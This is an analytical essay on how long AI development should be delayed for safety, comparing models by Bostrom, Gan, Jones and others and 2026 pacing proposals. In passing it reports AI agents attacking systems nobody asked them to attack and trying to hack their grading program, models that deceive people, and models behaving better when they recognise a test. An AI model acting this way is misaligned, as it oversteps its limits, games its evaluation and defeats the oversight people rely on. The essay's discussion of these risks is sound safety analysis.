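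Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers read the paper as a reason to hurry. This seems too harsh to me, because Bostrom limits the paper to "existing people" in its title and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Still, in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, and a reader could easily take that as his view of the whole question.

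### What small risks imply for spending

Growiec and Prettner (2026) put the acceptable risk far lower in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses the slang term for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and fairly strong diminishing returns to consumption, they find that society should build it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

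This figure depends on an extremely high value of life. The assumptions behind it imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 times what a person consumes in a year, whereas Jones uses six times, to match the value that Americans put on their lives. If Jones's value were used and the other assumptions stayed the same, the cut-off would be about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner also leave out most of what longer lives would add. In reply to Jones's point about cures, they argue that AI adds far more to the risk of extinction than it could remove, since other causes of extinction are so unlikely. But Jones was thinking mainly of ordinary deaths from cancer and heart disease, which are common.

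Growiec and Prettner's results on safety spending hold up better. Suppose AI is certain to arrive and has a 10% chance of killing everyone when it does. They calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% annual growth people who gave up 87.5% would return to today's standard of living within seven years. If growth were much slower, they would be willing to give up less.

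Growiec and Prettner also try a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of a later one, which they compare to the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Even then, they find that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption. Actual spending is far lower. They cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable.

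Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gets a similar answer without assuming rapid growth. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. According to Jones, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its income during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In the published version, he suggests that spending 5% of national income a year for two decades could be justified if the risk from AI is 1%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

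A government should not necessarily spend as much as people would pay to remove a risk, since the money may do little to reduce it. But even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a lot of spending. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending 1% of US income, about $300 billion, for one year would therefore be justified if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 11,000.

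## How long a delay is worth its cost

The 97% cut-off applies when the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom spends more of the 2026 paper on how long to wait if safety research makes the launch less dangerous but people die in the meantime.

### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom's simplest timing model has four quantities:

- *p*₀ is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers launched it today.
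- *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If the chance falls by a tenth each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the hazard rate of death before the launch. Bostrom uses 1/40 a year, which gives people 40 more years on average.
- *m*₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch, which he puts at 1/1,400.

If developers launch after *t* years, the average person can expect to live

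*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first part is the number of years before the launch. The second part is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that would follow.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Another year's wait lowers it by about five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait loses only 1.25% of the population who would have been saved. Waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each year removes less of it, and more of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch. The gain and the loss balance when the risk reaches

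(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

which is 18.6% here. The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall to that level:

*t** = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The best wait, *t**, is 0.67 years (about eight months) if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases people launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, and if it starts below that, they should launch immediately. The table gives the best wait for other rates of progress.

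| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None | 20 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress shortens the wait because people die and get little safety in return. Very fast progress shortens it because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest waits come in between. (If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the model recommends never launching.)

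### How many people die during the wait

The model overestimates deaths during a short wait. With a constant hazard of 1/40, 2.5% of the population dies every year. The actual figure is about 0.8%, because most people who can expect to live another 40 years will die towards the end of that period. This difference matters a great deal because only deaths before the launch affect the timing.

With a death rate of 0.8%, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes almost 11 years instead of eight months, and from 50% it takes 19 years. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. So if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about existing people has a good reason to accept a long delay.

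Discounting the future also lengthens the wait, because the centuries after the launch count for less. At 3% a year, and with Bostrom's original death rate, the wait starting at 50% grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It would not fall below 3.6 years however good that life was, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

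The best date also differs from person to person. An old person with eight years left to live should favour an immediate launch at any risk up to 54%. A young person with 60 years left should wait four years if the risk starts at 20%. Bostrom thinks poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that people there still have fewer years left on average. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

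This assumes that poor people would get the benefits promptly. Anyone who expects them to wait, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines, has less reason to hurry.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom doubts that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have built it but not yet released it, researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. At that stage, he expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

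Suppose a year of research on today's models would lower the risk from 20% to 18%, and a year of research on the finished system would lower it to 6%. The two pauses would lose about the same number of lives, but the later one would remove seven times as much risk. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing before full release. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

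When Bostrom lowers the death rate before launch to that of a healthy 20-year-old, fewer people die during the wait, so the best pauses get longer. They don't get dramatically longer, because most of the safety gains come early and he discounts the future at 3% a year.

Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If we ignore the safety work done between tests, one pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The developer should therefore base the launch date on the test results rather than fix it in advance. He points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

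A late pause is also the hardest to carry out, because the developer has to stop when the system is most valuable and rivals are perhaps only months behind. Bostrom accepts that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and he treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. If people decide an early pause was pointless, though, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

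### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

Bostrom's answers depend on *r*, and nobody knows its value. Gan's model allows for this uncertainty. In it, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and that no advance in AI will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not kill everyone.

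In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Each month of safety research adds an unknown amount to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−*S*). Gan's numerical scenario uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time at full speed from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything | 18 months | The AI Futures Project's judgement |
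| Chance of catastrophe in that time | 75% | The AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe if outside assessors cap the risk | 40% | The AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption |
| Share of computing power for safety research at full speed | 5% | Gan's assumption |
| Fall in all later hazards from a month of safety research at that share | 8.3% | Gan's calculation from the drop from 75% to 40% |

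Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work takes more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

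Gan proposes a "learn-then-replay" policy, in which an AI company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops AI along its original path, a year late. The company's computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that lowest level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed. The 75% is for research at the assumed productivity, and it would be higher if research were less productive. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and get no service for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, a version of the policy with seven and a half months of learning reduces that loss to 4.1% and also leaves a risk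 of 8%.

Gan calls the scenario's numbers judgements, not estimates. The model's figure for the productivity of safety research comes from the AI Futures Project's opinion that a cap on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so the model can't be evidence that safety research works that well. Gan also cites much lower risk figures from a group of forecasters, who gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and from surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5% to 10%.

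The year's delay would be worthwhile even if the risk at full speed were only 5%, provided that safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If everything else scaled down with that risk, the policy would cut it to about 0.3%, a reduction of 4.7 percentage points. Gan counts lost services but not deaths from delay. Including those deaths would lower the average person's chance of survival by at most 0.8 points, or 2.5 with Bostrom's death rate.

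If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower progress would leave the company operating each dangerous model for longer.

### Whether to pause early or late

Gan's results partly conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. In Gan's model, a model already in use can cause a catastrophe during the pause. If the company afterwards continues along the same path, a month's pause reduces the total hazard by about

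*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the share of later hazard that the month's research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of operating the current model for a month. At the start of the 18 months, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Ordinary deaths, at less than 0.001 a month, would hardly change it. But by the sixteenth month the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the journey is left to protect, that another month's pause does more harm than good.

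A year's pause at the start, with the capability researchers' computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early findings also lose their value. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. In this scenario, then, whether the company pauses at all matters much more than exactly when.

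### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Amodei's case for pacing resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks an extra year or two of work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

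Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had been much faster since about that summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

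According to a commenter on the forum LessWrong, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15% to 25%. If the chance is 20% and disaster means that everyone dies, a two-year delay must lower the risk to 18.7% to be worthwhile for people alive today. With Bostrom's higher death rate, it must lower the risk to about 16%. Both reductions are small compared with the one Amodei hopes for.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call (Geo News, *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?*, 2026). Others doubted his motives. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, said AI companies wanted to slow down partly because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. That may be true, but it doesn't affect how much risk a delay would remove.

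### What Anthropic's six weeks delayed

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

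The AI Futures Project's computer model suggests a much smaller effect. Lifland writes that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can still look for better methods during the six weeks.

He expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop stronger ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days by law, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. These restrict the research itself, and they apply again with every new model. Lifland gives these median estimates, which he describes as very uncertain:

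| Waiting period, if it applies throughout | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The difference between six weeks and three days also affects how many deaths a delay causes. If the benefits of AI arrive only three days later, about 510,000 people die in the extra time. An opponent of pacing might instead blame the delay for all of the deaths in six weeks, about seven million. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the 510,000 deaths, 51,000 people die because of the delay. The delay is still worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 160,000.

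A six-week delay might well gain safety researchers more than three days if colleagues who would have been training the model spend that time helping them. But one LessWrong reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one group of models and was now refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the delay if it were fake.

### One year, many years or until the work is done

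Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how quickly safety research will succeed. In his second essay, Amodei writes that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help, and he wants many years of slowdown. He seeks an agreement with China because the United States' lead is much shorter than the slowdown he wants.

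In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for stronger systems.

In the introduction to an interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says that Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still developing it, and the company could no longer risk slowing down if its models began to misbehave. This is a reason to pause before the last stage of development, because a company that can't keep its finished system secret has no time to study it.

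Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. If that risk falls by a tenth each year of delay, Bostrom's original formula gives an optimal delay of nine years. This is only a rough guide, because an AI takeover might leave many people alive.

### What restraint can buy, and what it can cost

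Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Having AI do the safety research helps, but that research also takes time. He says people who reject restraint while admitting that survival might require it are in effect planning to die if it does.

He is most confident about preparing to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". Governments could learn to monitor large collections of chips and settle how an agreement would work, then use these powers only if the evidence became more worrying. They would then be able to delay later without holding up any cures in the meantime. But Bostrom warns that even preparing could do some harm, because a strong system for enforcing a pause might push a country towards dictatorship.

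Carlsmith accepts that restraint would delay benefits to people alive now and might leave civilisation exposed to other dangers for longer. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power, or that democracies would give up their lead to authoritarian governments. A badly run slowdown could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where the public would see less of it.

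Neither Bostrom's formula nor Gan's model includes these harms, which could outweigh the deaths from delay. Suppose a year's pause lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points but has a 3% chance of producing a lasting dictatorship. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction should reject the pause, even if it delays no cures. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

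### What each side would have to measure

Above all, both sides need to know how much a month of safety work lowers the risk. With a starting risk of 10% and Bostrom's own death rate, his formula gives a best wait of zero if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. If safety work removes 8.3% of the risk each month, as in Gan's scenario, the best wait is about 17 months.

A short pause would need far less safety progress to justify it. At today's death rate, a month's delay lowers the average person's chance of survival by at most 0.07 percentage points. If the risk from AI is 10%, the month is worthwhile if it removes about 1/160 of that risk. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, removing 1/1,600 would be enough. Supporters of delay would have to show that a month of safety work achieves this, and that what researchers learn from one model still works on a stronger one.

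Opponents of a pause could win the argument by showing that safety research makes almost no progress until stronger models exist, or that a pause would lead researchers to do less of it. They would also need a better estimate of how many deaths AI would prevent and how soon, because each month of delay must improve safety more to be justified if the benefit is large and would arrive quickly.

Researchers could begin by keeping a model's abilities fixed while a safety team works on it for three months. Outside testers would count how often the model broke its instructions before and after that work, using tests the team had never seen. The team would then apply the same methods to a stronger model to see how much of the improvement carried over. This experiment could show that a safety method hardly works, or stops working on stronger models, before a government relies on that method to decide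 how long to wait. It can't measure the chance of extinction, because testers can count only failures that happen fairly often, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.
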